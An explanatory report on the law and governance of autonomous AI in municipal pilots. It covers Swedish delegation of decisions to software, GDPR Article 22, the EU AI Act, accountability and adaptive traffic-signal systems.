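# Governance and accountability for autonomous AI in city pilot projects

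## What it means for a city's AI to act on its own

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to check building plans, sort benefit claims, time traffic lights, answer residents' questions and write up meetings. In most of these uses, the software provides decision support, meaning that it recommends or flags something and an official makes the decision. AI acts autonomously when its output takes effect without a person first approving that particular case, such as when it issues a permit or changes a traffic light. If the output settles something about a person or a business, such as a claim or a fine, it is an automated decision. The National Academies, which advise US governments on science, make much the same distinction in their guidance for states and localities, which covers both systems that decide directly and those that materially inform a decision about services or rights.

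Cities tend to begin with a pilot, a small-scale trial. The software in a pilot needs more than technical ability to act without approval. Someone must have the legal power to delegate the decision to it, someone must answer for its mistakes, and someone must be able to refer a case to a person or stop the system.

### Three kinds of system

Benefits, permits and fines belong together because the system's output affects an identifiable person, who may lose money or a home and may want to contest it. Cities have fewer such systems than one might expect. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty cases and found that municipalities mostly use AI to streamline everyday services, while federal agencies more often run the systems for surveillance and enforcement. Dedyaev chose the cases to bring out patterns, so they cannot show how common each use is. Some cities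 do use AI to penalise people, for example in parking enforcement.

Other systems run equipment or vehicles, such as traffic signals or robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Dulko's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the American Planning Association, describes a traffic-management system that takes in readings from road sensors and cameras, filters out faulty ones, and works out queue lengths, pedestrian waiting times and bus delays. It then forecasts the effects of several possible responses, picks one, lengthens or shortens a green phase, and monitors the road to decide whether to keep or reverse the change. No official could approve each change, and nobody has to justify an individual red light to a driver. The important judgement comes earlier, when somebody decides how much longer pedestrians should wait so that buses can run faster.

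An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that does office work in several steps by using other systems. For instance, it might search a database and then open a request in another department's queue. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials says a person sets the agent's goal and boundaries instead of directing each step. Phoenix and Montgomery County, Maryland, have added virtual assistants to their 311 services, the US contact point for non-emergency requests. The assistants answer questions and route requests to the right department, but Dulko notes that they work within fixed scripts. If an agent has more freedom, a mistake in an early step can spread through every system it uses afterwards.

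These kinds are not clearly separated, and Dulko counts the traffic system as an agent too. It helps to distinguish them by whether the output changes a person's legal position, a physical thing in the street, or a record in an office. An agent that only changes records can still harm a resident by sending a housing complaint to the wrong queue, and the resident gets no decision letter to appeal against.

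### A ladder of autonomy

Within each kind, systems differ in when a person comes in.

| Rung | What the official does | If the official does nothing | City example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system suggests | Decides, with the suggestion to hand | No decision | Building-plan review in San José |
| It acts after approval | Says yes or no to a prepared action | No action | Parking scan cars in Amsterdam |
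| It acts unless a person objects | Watches, and overrides if necessary | The action stands | Adaptive traffic signals in Alexandria, Virginia |
| It acts and staff audit later | Checks afterwards | The action stands, errors included | Instant solar permits in Denver |

The line between decision support and autonomous action runs between approving and objecting.

San José and both the City and County of Los Angeles are testing or introducing software that reads building plans, flags possible building code violations and drafts comments before or alongside a human reviewer. A flag prompts the reviewer to look more closely, but the reviewer can ignore it.

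Dutch parking enforcement shows how weak a check human approval can become. A car with cameras photographs number plates, and software looks up whether each vehicle has a right to park. If it finds none, a staff member checks the case before the city issues a fine. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, estimated in *Inzet van scanautos voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) that at least forty municipalities use such cars, which make 250 to 375 million scans a year and lead to 3 to 5 million fines. It estimated that more than 10% of the fines are unjustified. Staff missed these errors. They usually check cases remotely, and only a limited number of municipalities still send someone to the spot, where a person can see the whole situation. The national algorithm register on Overheid.nl is a public list of automated systems that the government uses. In its entry there,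 Amsterdam concedes that a fine can go out in error if the algorithm and the staff member checking it both misread the same plate. The driver can view the photograph online and has six weeks to object.

Adaptive signals cannot wait for approval, so in Alexandria, and in pilots in Maricopa County, Arizona, the software changes signal timing by itself in near-real time. The software is acting subject to human objection only if somebody is watching and can step in. Dulko lists the handling of overrides among the things an agency has to define for itself. A city that has not defined how overrides work is either auditing the changes afterwards or not checking them at all.

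The solar permits come from SolarAPP+, an online portal whose development was led by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis* explains that the portal checks an installer's entries against building, electrical and fire codes, immediately approves designs that comply, and produces a checklist for the later inspection. In a later review, NREL reported a median review time of zero days, compared with nine business days for ordinary applications. Denver had issued 829 permits this way by late 2024, according to the SolarAPP Foundation. The risk is limited because the software applies written rules to a standard kind of installation, and an inspector can still catch mistakes afterwards.

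*Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) uses a different scale, with four tiers from least to most autonomous: "tool", "assistant", "associate" and "pioneer". A pioneer explores new policies while people review the strategic results. An associate carries out routine tasks and a person steps in on exceptions, so the traffic signals and the solar permits would share a tier. For accountability it is better to separate them, because an engineer watching a junction can still prevent harm, while an inspector who arrives weeks later can only have it put right.

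### Who has to answer

People use "accountability" for anything from openness to good service. The most useful definition for a city is the narrow one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a council, a court, an auditor or an ombudsman, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements is not accountability under this definition. Publishing an entry in an algorithm register is transparency, which a forum may need, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. Approving a system in advance is control. Software cannot be the actor under this definition, so a person or an organisation must be.

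Suppose a city's system refuses a claim for help with rent because it has matched the applicant with someone else's earnings. The applicant asks the benefits department why, but the department does not know because the matching rules belong to the vendor. The vendor's contract may require it to keep the service running but not to explain individual refusals. Accountability has then failed at its first stage, which is providing information. Dedyaev considers dependence on private vendors a general weakness of public-sector AI because it widens information gaps and limits independent audit. Dedyaev also finds that local governments often fall back on informal and inconsistent ways of holding anyone to account.

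Suppose the vendor cooperates and the cause is found. The applicant then faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across several people. One team in the department connected the earnings data, another chose how close a match had to be, a third signed the contract, and the manager who approved it all has moved to another job. A city can address this by naming an official who must answer for how the system is used and what it does. But naming an official does little good if that person cannot change the matching rule or see the system's records, which they need to explain to the council what happened.

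The council may be the weak point as well. If its members receive only average processing times, they cannot ask about a particular refused claim. If they can ask but have no power to amend the system, stop it or make anyone's position uncomfortable, there is no possibility of consequences. Bovens defines consequences fairly broadly. Bad publicity counts, and an ombudsman often cannot impose a formal penalty but may still be very effective in getting redress.

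A court can instead hold the city liable as an organisation, without working out which employee did what. The applicant then gets the money, but the faulty matching rule may stay in place for the next person. Bovens thinks it morally more adequate to judge each official by their actual contribution, but with software that is possible only if the city has recorded who chose each setting and when.

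### What a pilot is

A pilot is a trial, limited by time, place or case type, that a city runs to decide whether to continue. Calling a project a pilot has little legal effect by itself. Unless a statute makes an exception for experiments, a driver fined during a trial owes the money, and the city needs the same authority to demand it as it would after the trial. In practice, a pilot usually has a small budget and a small team, and everyone involved considers it provisional.

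At best, a pilot produces evidence that a desk exercise could not. During the SolarAPP+ pilots, the portal handled on average 9% of solar permits in the participating places, and the installations it approved passed inspection about as often as those with traditional permits, according to the SolarAPP Foundation's *What is SolarAPP's impact on jurisdictions?* After the full launch, the share rose to 37%. The foundation has an interest in the product, but inspection pass rates are the right measure, and a city can check them itself.

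Pilot status can also delay scrutiny. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a study of British councils, quotes officers at one authority who take a tool to their ethics board "before we move out of pilot", so that the board can judge whether to continue. The board therefore gives its view after the tool has been in use, though other checks apply before then. Every AI initiative there needs a data protection assessment, which the data protection officer can use to block it, and an assessment of its effect on groups that equality law protects. Buckinghamshire Council, by contrast, set up a governance board before it introduced Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

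Late scrutiny matters more because pilots do not reliably end. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which concerns national governments, reports a "proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale" and attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring what AI achieves. If cities have the same problem, a review scheduled for the decision to expand may never take place, while the system continues to handle cases.

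The argument for lighter oversight is that checks take a lot of time. One officer told Fenning that a project needing perhaps three days of work took about seven months, and blamed the security requirements. That complaint is fair for a tool that drafts minutes, but much weaker for a system that refuses claims, because a refusal harms the claimant just as much when only fifty other people are in the trial.

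### How common it is in late 2026

Autonomous action still appears uncommon in city government, outside ambitious programmes such as Dubai's AI agents. Dulko judged in January 2026 that most deployments of agents were "experimental or narrowly scoped". Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies from UK local government. The largest group, thirty, concerned generative AI for jobs such as note-taking, translation and drafting, and another seventeen were chatbots. A few came closer to acting alone, including a planned Glasgow trial of AI that controls traffic lights to speed up buses. Councils choose which projects to publicise, so if anything the collection probably overstates how common adventurous projects are. Both reviews predate most of 2026, however, and by September the OECD's working group was describing a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act.

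A survey for Google Cloud, which sells AI agents, produced a higher figure, with 55% of 251 senior public-sector leaders saying that their organisations already used such agents. The survey question did not cover whether the agents do anything without approval. Official lists such as New York's don't show this either, because they count the tools that agencies report, not the actions those tools take on their own. Even *The Agentic City*, a framework from Harvard's Data-Smart programme for running local government with AI agents, is presented as a vision and keeps public employees working alongside the software.

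Labels add to the confusion. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the Dutch scan cars as an "automated fining system", under the title *Dutch AI-Powered Parking Scanners Issue Hundreds of Thousands of Wrongful Fines* (2026). DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) likewise attributes the errors to the technology. Yet a member of staff approves every one of those fines, and another scan-car entry on Overheid.nl accordingly describes the process as involving no automated decision-making. That description of the procedure is correct, but a driver can't learn from it whether the person checking had time to look properly or could see enough in a photograph to notice an error.

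Some officials expect to give AI more autonomy soon. One council officer whom Fenning interviewed works under a policy that requires a person to verify every decision, but expects that to change for the simplest regulatory cases, which the officer called "basically black and white". The council had updated the policy in the month of the interview and would probably update it again within six months.

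## Finding the legal power to let a machine decide

A city's software can decide a case only if someone with the power to decide has lawfully delegated that power to it. Local government law usually names the people and bodies who may receive such power, and its drafters rarely had software in mind. In Sweden, the municipality of Trelleborg used software to decide social assistance claims years before parliament gave municipalities clear authority to do so.

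### Trelleborg automates social assistance

Trelleborg, which has about 40,000 inhabitants, used robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed rules to copy, check and calculate in place of a clerk. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describes how it worked. First-time applicants met a caseworker in person. After that they had to reapply every month, and those who did so online entered their income and expenses. The software compared these with the previous month's figures, fetched tax, income and student-loan records from a database that drew on seven agencies, and made a decision. If the applicant's situation had changed significantly, the software passed the case to a caseworker instead.

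Ranerup and Henriksen's case study, *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, reports that by August 2017 the software handled about 70% of applications with caseworkers' help. It decided 41% of those, a little under 30% of all applications, and paid out the money, while caseworkers dealt with refusals by hand. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch put the share at around one in three reapplications. Internal documents had predicted that the software would decide more cases on its own, but its share seems to have grown little.

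Reports of the time saved vary. *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, an entry on the OECD's innovation website, reports that handling time fell from ten days to one. AlgorithmWatch reported a fall from two days to less than a minute. The larger saving came mostly from an earlier reform. Trelleborg simplified its process and moved applications online in 2015, and 97% of applicants got a decision within a day that year, before the software made any decisions. Automating the decisions then removed most of the short wait that remained.

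The effect on staff is harder to isolate. The municipality wanted caseworkers to spend less time on documents and more time meeting people. It also moved social assistance from social services to its labour market agency. It told AlgorithmWatch that its spending on assistance fell after it introduced the software and staff changed jobs. Caseworkers were also pressing applicants harder to find work, so the software may have had little to do with the fall. Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed eight politicians, managers and caseworkers but no applicants.

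Another municipality, Kungsbacka, adopted the model in 2018, and 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, though some later returned. A union representative told AlgorithmWatch that the automated part might be illegal and that the model required a major reorganisation of municipal services. The caseworkers feared that by focusing on getting people into jobs, they could lose sight of a person's whole situation and miss problems such as risks to a child's welfare. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions by early 2020.

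### Why most authorities thought it unlawful

In Swedish municipalities, committees of politicians hold the power to decide individual cases. The Local Government Act let a committee delegate that power to a group of its members, a single member, a substitute or an employee, but did not mention software. According to AlgorithmWatch, everyone who had assessed the question, except Trelleborg and its lawyers, concluded that a committee could not delegate decisions to software.

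Trelleborg, which also resisted a journalist's request for the software's code, argued that every applicant was assessed individually, because a caseworker had met each one at the start and a person checked any new circumstances. One of its managers told Ranerup and Henriksen that the formal decision rested on a caseworker's judgement. On that view, the software only carried out a decision a person had already made. The argument is weak for monthly renewals, because each one led to a new decision based on figures no caseworker had seen.

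Since 2018 the Administrative Procedure Act had allowed state agencies to make automated decisions, and they used this power for parental benefits and dental subsidies. The Act also covers much municipal casework, but other statutes override it where their rules differ, and the Local Government Act had its own rules on who could make decisions. The state could therefore lawfully automate a decision on parental benefit for a parent in Trelleborg, but on the prevailing view the municipality could not automate one on social assistance, a difference unrelated to the risk to the parent.

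Swedish municipalities mostly avoided the legal risk of automating decisions. In a 2019 survey by SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, 8% used some form of automation and only Trelleborg used it to make decisions. The Local Government Act did not stop the others from automating every step before the decision.

### The 2022 amendment

In its bill *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022), the Swedish government proposed letting municipalities delegate decisions to software, arguing that there was no good reason to treat them differently from state agencies, whose experience of automated decisions had been mostly good. The amendment, *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2022), took effect on 1 July 2022. Under chapter 6, section 37, a committee may now delegate its power to an "automated decision function" for a particular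 case or a group of cases. The committee is responsible for the software's decisions, as it is for an employee's.

Section 38 limits this in two ways. First, only the committee may decide certain matters, including the goals, scope and quality of a service, and the exercise of authority over individuals in cases that raise a matter of principle or are otherwise of major importance. Second, other matters may be delegated to an employee but not to software.

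| Software may not decide | Example | The government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cases open only to legality review | A grant to a sports club | The parties lack the full rights to see the file, respond to evidence and have mistakes corrected |
| Decisions that nobody can appeal | A resident's parking permit | No court can examine the case |
| Procurement | Awarding a contract | The Administrative Procedure Act does not fully apply |
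| Authorisation and choice systems, in which residents choose among approved providers | Approving a private home-care company | The Act does not fully apply to most of them |

A later amendment with the same title, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), added the word "authorisation" to the last category on 1 January 2024.

The exclusion of legality review depends on a distinction between two kinds of appeal. In an ordinary administrative appeal, the court normally considers whether the decision was lawful and appropriate, and can replace it. In a legality review, the court in principle considers only lawfulness and can only annul the decision. The government wanted software to decide only where people had the stronger protection of an ordinary appeal.

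A decision that passes section 38 may still need a person because of another law. SKR's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (2022), a circular to its members, gives as examples adoption inquiries, where only a human can meet the legal requirements for the investigator, and decisions that the law reserves for a head teacher. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires clear reasons for any decision that affects someone's situation more than slightly. Software can give such reasons more easily when it grants a request under a clear rule, using information that the applicant supplied. The government expected that in most cases software would approve the applications that met the requirements and pass the rest to staff.

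The guidance is less clear about facts such as where someone lives or how far they live from a school. The government appeared to offer these as conditions that software could check, but SKR's circular uses them as examples of assessments that count against automation. The government's reading seems better for an address in the population register, while SKR's makes sense if somebody has to judge whether a person really lives there. The government declined to set an exact boundary, leaving it to be settled in practice.

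Before delegating, the committee has to check that the law permits automation for that type of case and consider what could go wrong. It also needs staff authorized to handle cases the software cannot process and to correct decisions. It can take back a case before the software decides it, or withdraw the delegation. Sundsvall, another municipality, opens its *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* with the exclusions in section 38.

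### Whether the full council should have to agree

Four Moderate Party members of parliament's constitution committee supported a motion by Enström, *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125 Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, that would let a municipal committee delegate decisions to software only with the full council's consent. The motion compared this with the existing rule for remote attendance at committee meetings, which a committee could allow only if the council had permitted it. Its supporters also wanted municipalities to publish the source code and tell people when software had decided their case.

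Konstitutionsutskottet's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* records that the majority disagreed and recommended that parliament reject the motion. The majority preferred a single, simple system of delegation. Enström signed the report on the committee's behalf but was among the dissenters. The government had pointed out that local committees had not needed the council's consent for any delegation since the Local Government Act of 1991, and that a council could still debate automation when it set guidelines or a budget.

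Uniform rules are easier to follow, but delegating to software differs from delegating to an employee because a wrong rule in the software affects every case it decides, whereas a caseworker who misreads a rule affects only their own cases. That is a good reason for a council to debate delegation to software openly before a pilot starts. Swedish law does not prevent a council from requiring this debate in its guidelines.

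### Three decisions put to the test

Gothenburg uses the new power for safety alarms, which let older people call for help from home. An alarm is a form of assistance under the Social Services Act, so an applicant can bring an ordinary administrative appeal, and a routine alarm hardly raises a matter of principle. The city's committee for older people and care has delegated the decision to an "automated decision function (robot)", among others. Göteborgs Stad's *Delegationsordning äldre samt vård- och omsorgsnämnden* (2023), which the committee last revised in March 2026, lists the robot alongside social workers and on-call managers. The robot also has authority over the alarm fee.

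Under the working instructions, Göteborgs Stad's *Äldre samt vård- och omsorgsförvaltningens rutin för handläggning av trygghetslarm* (2025), the robot, called Görel, then opens a case, grants the alarm, sends an order to the provider and notifies the applicant. It also handles the fee if the applicant accepts the maximum rate. It leaves the case to a social worker if the alarm is for an address other than the registered one, or if the applicant already has an alarm or certain other services, such as personal assistance or a place in a care home. Four weeks after the decision, a social worker checks with the person that the alarm is in place and working.

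This arrangement fits the law well because the robot only approves applications. A social worker who handles an application by hand must assess whether the person needs the alarm, can use it, and could have the need met in some other way, but the instructions describe no such assessment by the robot. Gothenburg has in effect made alarms available to anyone who applies and meets a few conditions, which is a policy choice as well as a technical one. The robot also has wider written authority than it uses. Under the delegation order, the power to grant assistance includes the power to refuse it unless the order provides otherwise, and the entry on alarms contains no exception for the robot. A short amendment could limit the robot's authority to approvals.

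The order's general rules also fit software awkwardly. For example, only the original decision-maker or a court may change a decision, so it is unclear which member of staff may correct the robot. The order does specify that a unit manager decides on requests from people who object to automated decision-making under data protection law.

A city cannot let software decide on a resident's parking permit because nobody can appeal the decision, although the permit seems even better suited to automation, since it depends largely on an address and a vehicle. The government admitted in the bill that EU law might not require a right of appeal in every case, but without a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, it chose the cautious reading and required one. A city can still have software prepare the permit for an official to approve.

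The monthly renewal of social assistance, Trelleborg's original case, falls in between. The applicant can appeal, and employees already make such decisions under delegation, so section 38 is unlikely to prevent automation. A renewal for a single adult whose income has not changed is probably suitable, especially if staff continue to handle refusals. A household with children is a harder case, because SKR regarded the child's right to be heard, under the Social Services Act then in force, as an obstacle to automated decisions. A new Act has since replaced that one, and a committee would have to check its wording before delegating such cases.

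### When an official's signature is not enough

The Swedish exclusions follow from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Granting or refusing housing benefit has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Consent is a poor basis for a city, because someone who needs money for rent cannot easily refuse.

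Cities therefore need a law that lets a machine decide. The Swedish government relied on the safeguards in the Administrative Procedure Act, including access to the file, correction of errors and appeal. Lund University's law faculty noted during the consultation that others had questioned whether these were enough. The government kept its view and also rejected a proposal from Centrum för rättvisa, a civil liberties group, for a right to have any automated decision reconsidered on request.

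Having an official sign each decision became a riskier way for a city to avoid Article 22 in December 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could would be outside the article.

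The case concerned a private loan, so applying it to a city is an inference, but the gap would be the same. Suppose a vendor's system scores claims for housing benefit, and an official refuses every claim with a low score without looking further. The score then determines the outcome, even though the official's name is on the letter. European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant information. Under that guidance, a staff member's approval of a Dutch parking fine from a photograph may or may not count as human involvement, depending on how carefully they look.

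The ruling also matters for the Swedish exclusions. A clerk who approves parking permits without reading them has not formally delegated anything to software. But if the decisions are significant enough for Article 22, the city may still be making automated decisions without a law that authorises them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a permission with conditions, but authorisation by law remained one of them.

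### How other countries grant or limit the power

German administrative law has a stricter general rule. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. The states, whose law governs most municipal work, have largely similar provisions. A city that wants to automate a permit must therefore first find a rule that allows it for that permit. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code covers social benefits and requires no separate permission. It allows automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must still consider relevant facts that the applicant provides and the automated process would miss.

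Finnish authorities were already automating decisions while the Ministry of Justice was drafting general rules for them, according to *Automatiskt beslutsfattande* (2021), a presentation by Kommunförbundet, the association of Finnish municipalities. The rules took effect in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made whatever judgement it needs. The second condition resembles Trelleborg's defence, though each month an official would have to assess anything new that required judgement. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance, which leaves little room for a model that learns its own. Finland also regulates how an authority develops, introduces and maintains the automated process.

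The United Kingdom relaxed its data protection rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new provisions, which have applied since February 2026, an organisation may make significant automated decisions with most kinds of personal data without relying on consent, a contract or a specific law. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision still counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

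An English council that wants to automate benefit decisions may find that data protection law allows it, but that its power to delegate those decisions to software is as doubtful as Trelleborg's was. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, and does not mention software. The council should settle whether it has this power before the pilot, because a claimant who loses money could raise the question in court.

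New York State's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated decision systems in areas such as public benefits without continuing human review. Legislators narrowed the act in early 2025, and it now deals mainly with disclosing automated hiring tools, keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems and protecting employees' rights. Because the act is directed at state agencies, a city in New York must look to its charter and the laws governing each service to find out whether it may automate a decision.

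### What the EU AI Act requires of a city

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and deployers of AI systems, but it does not give a city the power to automate a decision. A city is usually a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and some safety functions in road traffic.

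For these uses, a city must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. If the city controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public bodies must register their use of most such systems and assess the effect on fundamental rights before they begin, though road-traffic systems do not need this assessment.

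These duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as decisions about benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Software like Trelleborg's or Gothenburg's may fall outside the Act, because the definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A city could then refuse claims automatically with no duties under the Act, while a city whose machine-learning model advised an official on eligibility would have many. Article 22 does not distinguish between rule-based and machine-learning systems. A city that starts a benefits pilot in early 2027 will not yet have the Act's high-risk duties, but it needs a valid delegation and a basis under Article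 22 from the first automated decision.

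## Choosing which decisions to hand over

A decision that a city can lawfully automate may still be a poor choice for a first pilot. The team planning a pilot can compare candidates by asking how much judgement each decision takes, whether the software would refuse requests or only grant them, and whether staff could undo a mistake. It also matters how many people a mistake would affect and whether anyone would notice it.

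### What makes a decision suitable

A decision needs no judgement if any two competent officials with the same file would reach the same answer. This applies to establishing the facts as well as to interpreting the rule. A benefit rule may set clear rates for couples and single people, but an official may still have to judge whether two people who share a flat are a couple.

Granting an application and refusing one are different decisions, even when the software applies the same rule to both. Dedyaev separates support-oriented systems, which widen access to services, from control-oriented systems, which impose penalties or restrict access, and classifies a mixed system by the function with the most direct consequences for people. By that standard, a permit system that begins to refuse applications has moved from support to control, though its code may hardly have changed. Wrongly granting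 an application can also harm people, such as the neighbours of an unsafe extension or a family that must repay a benefit it has already spent.

Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A city can cancel a wrongly issued parking permit within a day, but it cannot restore a tenancy that someone lost because their housing benefit came two months late.

A mistake that affects few people can be as bad as one that affects many, because it may take longer to notice. If software rejects every application, people will complain that morning, but a fault that rejects only applicants with two surnames may go on for years. Applicants it wrongly refuses may assume the refusal was right, and those it wrongly approves have little reason to complain. A city that automates approvals therefore needs its own way of finding errors.

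Few decisions do well on every test. A city can accept a weakness if something else compensates for it. For example, a later inspection can catch a mistake made in approving a building permit. Errors that nobody would notice are the hardest to compensate for, because the pilot's results will look good despite them.

### Bus cards in Sundsvall

Sundsvall, in northern Sweden, automated its handling of school transport applications in two steps. Before 2019, a caseworker filled about ten binders a year with paper applications. An application took a week at best, and forms sometimes went back and forth by post. The municipality then moved applications online and had software check the pupil's address, school, distance and any after-school place. The software wrote up its findings and an official made the decision. Sundsvalls kommun (2021) reported that a case could now take a day.

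The second step came on 1 July 2022, when the new delegation rule took effect. Sundsvall first used the rule for upper-secondary pupils' bus cards, about 1,000 cases a year. Software already checked the distance between home and school in these cases, and from then on it also made the decision.

Sundsvalls kommun's *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022) describes the preparation, which began that January. Operational staff, lawyers and technical staff wrote a guideline for the whole municipal group and a checklist for individual decisions. They assessed the data protection risks and interviewed pupils who applied for bus cards, asking what risks they saw. Pupils and guardians were generally positive. The manager responsible for automation said the technical changes were small.

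Besides legal questions, the checklist includes the question of whether some cases need manual handling because they involve weighing or judgement. Under the checklist, a purely executive decision, which leaves no room for independent assessment, needs no delegation. One example is a benefit based on the distance between home and school. Sundsvalls kommun thus treated the bus card as a rule-bound decision, despite SKR's doubts about distance to school.

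The bus card also does well on refusals, reversibility and hidden errors, which the checklist doesn't cover. A pupil can check the distance on a map, and a wrong refusal costs some bus fares until an official corrects it. Sundsvalls kommun also published the source code, so anyone who can read it can check how the software applies the rule.

Sundsvall planned to hand over decisions on special school diets next, in August 2022, but these are a less obvious choice. Granting every request would be fairly safe, but if the software refused one or recorded an allergy wrongly, a child could become ill before anyone noticed. Requests can also reveal a pupil's health or religion, and the checklist sets stricter conditions for sensitive data.

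The second step, automating the decision itself, probably saved little time. Handling time for school transport had already fallen from a week to a day while an official still made each decision. Even if an official spent ten minutes on each bus card, automating 1,000 decisions a year would save less than 170 hours.

### How adaptive signals choose green times

Adaptive traffic signals have met much less resistance than automated social assistance did in Kungsbacka, probably in part because traffic lights were already automatic. Adaptive signals replace timing plans that engineers prepared in advance, or simpler equipment that reacts to a waiting car, rather than decisions that officials made case by case.

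*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a traffic-signal system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that runs on a computer in the control cabinet at each junction. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and the software groups them into queues and platoons. It then looks for the order for letting the groups through that causes the least total delay. It builds schedules one group at a time. When several partial schedules contain the same groups and end with the same one, it keeps only the schedule with the least delay, so it does not have to work through every possible order. In the pilot, it looked 120 seconds ahead and could revise its plan every second.

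An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The main road has a green light, and two cars are waiting on a side street. A group of twelve cars is approaching on the main road and will take 20 seconds to pass. Each change of the lights takes 5 seconds, and the side street needs 5 seconds of green.

If the group of twelve cars on the main road is 15 seconds away, the two cars on the side street can go first and the main road will be green again just in time. The two cars wait 5 seconds each, a total delay of 10 car-seconds. Holding them until the group had passed would raise the total to 80. If the group is only 5 seconds away, letting the side street go first would delay the twelve cars by 10 seconds each, for a total of 130 car-seconds including the side street's wait. Making the two cars wait for the group causes a delay of only 60 car-seconds, so the main road stays green.

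Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles it is about to release, so that they can plan further ahead.

The calculation counts vehicles, which is also a policy choice about how to treat everyone else. Smith and colleagues listed better service for pedestrians and priority for buses among the improvements still under way after the pilot. Carnegie Mellon University later expected an upgrade to increase pedestrians' walking time by 20 to 70%, depending on the junction.

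Surtrac sends requests to the ordinary signal controller, which switches the lamps and still enforces minimum and maximum green times and the transitions between phases. City staff can adjust those limits. If sensors or the network fail for a long time, Surtrac can fall back on default timings, and the junction can easily return to its original settings.

A separate device in the cabinet, the malfunction management unit, guards against conflicting greens. Technicians program it with the movements that can safely have green at the same time. It monitors the signals that reach the lamps, and if two conflicting greens appear, it overrides the controller and sets the junction to flashing lights. Econolite (2021), a manufacturer's specification, requires the controller to display the unit's conflict and flash status and to compare the unit's programming with its own. The unit works the same way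 whether the request came from AI or a fixed timetable. It does not prevent a green that is safe but badly timed, such as one that leaves pedestrians waiting for three minutes.

### Direct control and advice compared

Hangzhou's City Brain, which Alibaba developed with the local government, also sets signals directly. It uses cameras to follow traffic and turns lights green or red, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020). China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) dates the traffic pilot to April 2016 and reports that police in one district ran more than 60 field tests in a few months. Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported a modest increase in traffic speed from an early trial, and Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reported a larger one later.

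Google's Green Light leaves decisions about signal timing to engineers. It models traffic using driving data from Google Maps and recommends changes to existing timing plans. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* describes how the city's traffic engineers have applied these recommendations since April 2024.

| System | Who changes the timing | Reported effect | Source of the figures |
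|---|---|---|---|
| Surtrac, Pittsburgh | Software, as often as every second | 26% less travel time and 41% less waiting on twelve routes | Its developers, in 2012 |
| City Brain, Hangzhou | Software | Speeds up about 3% in an early trial, and later 15.3% at 128 junctions | News reports quoting local officials |
| Green Light, Boston | City engineers, on Google's recommendation | 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer stops on average at newly retimed junctions | The city, with the traffic-data company INRIX |

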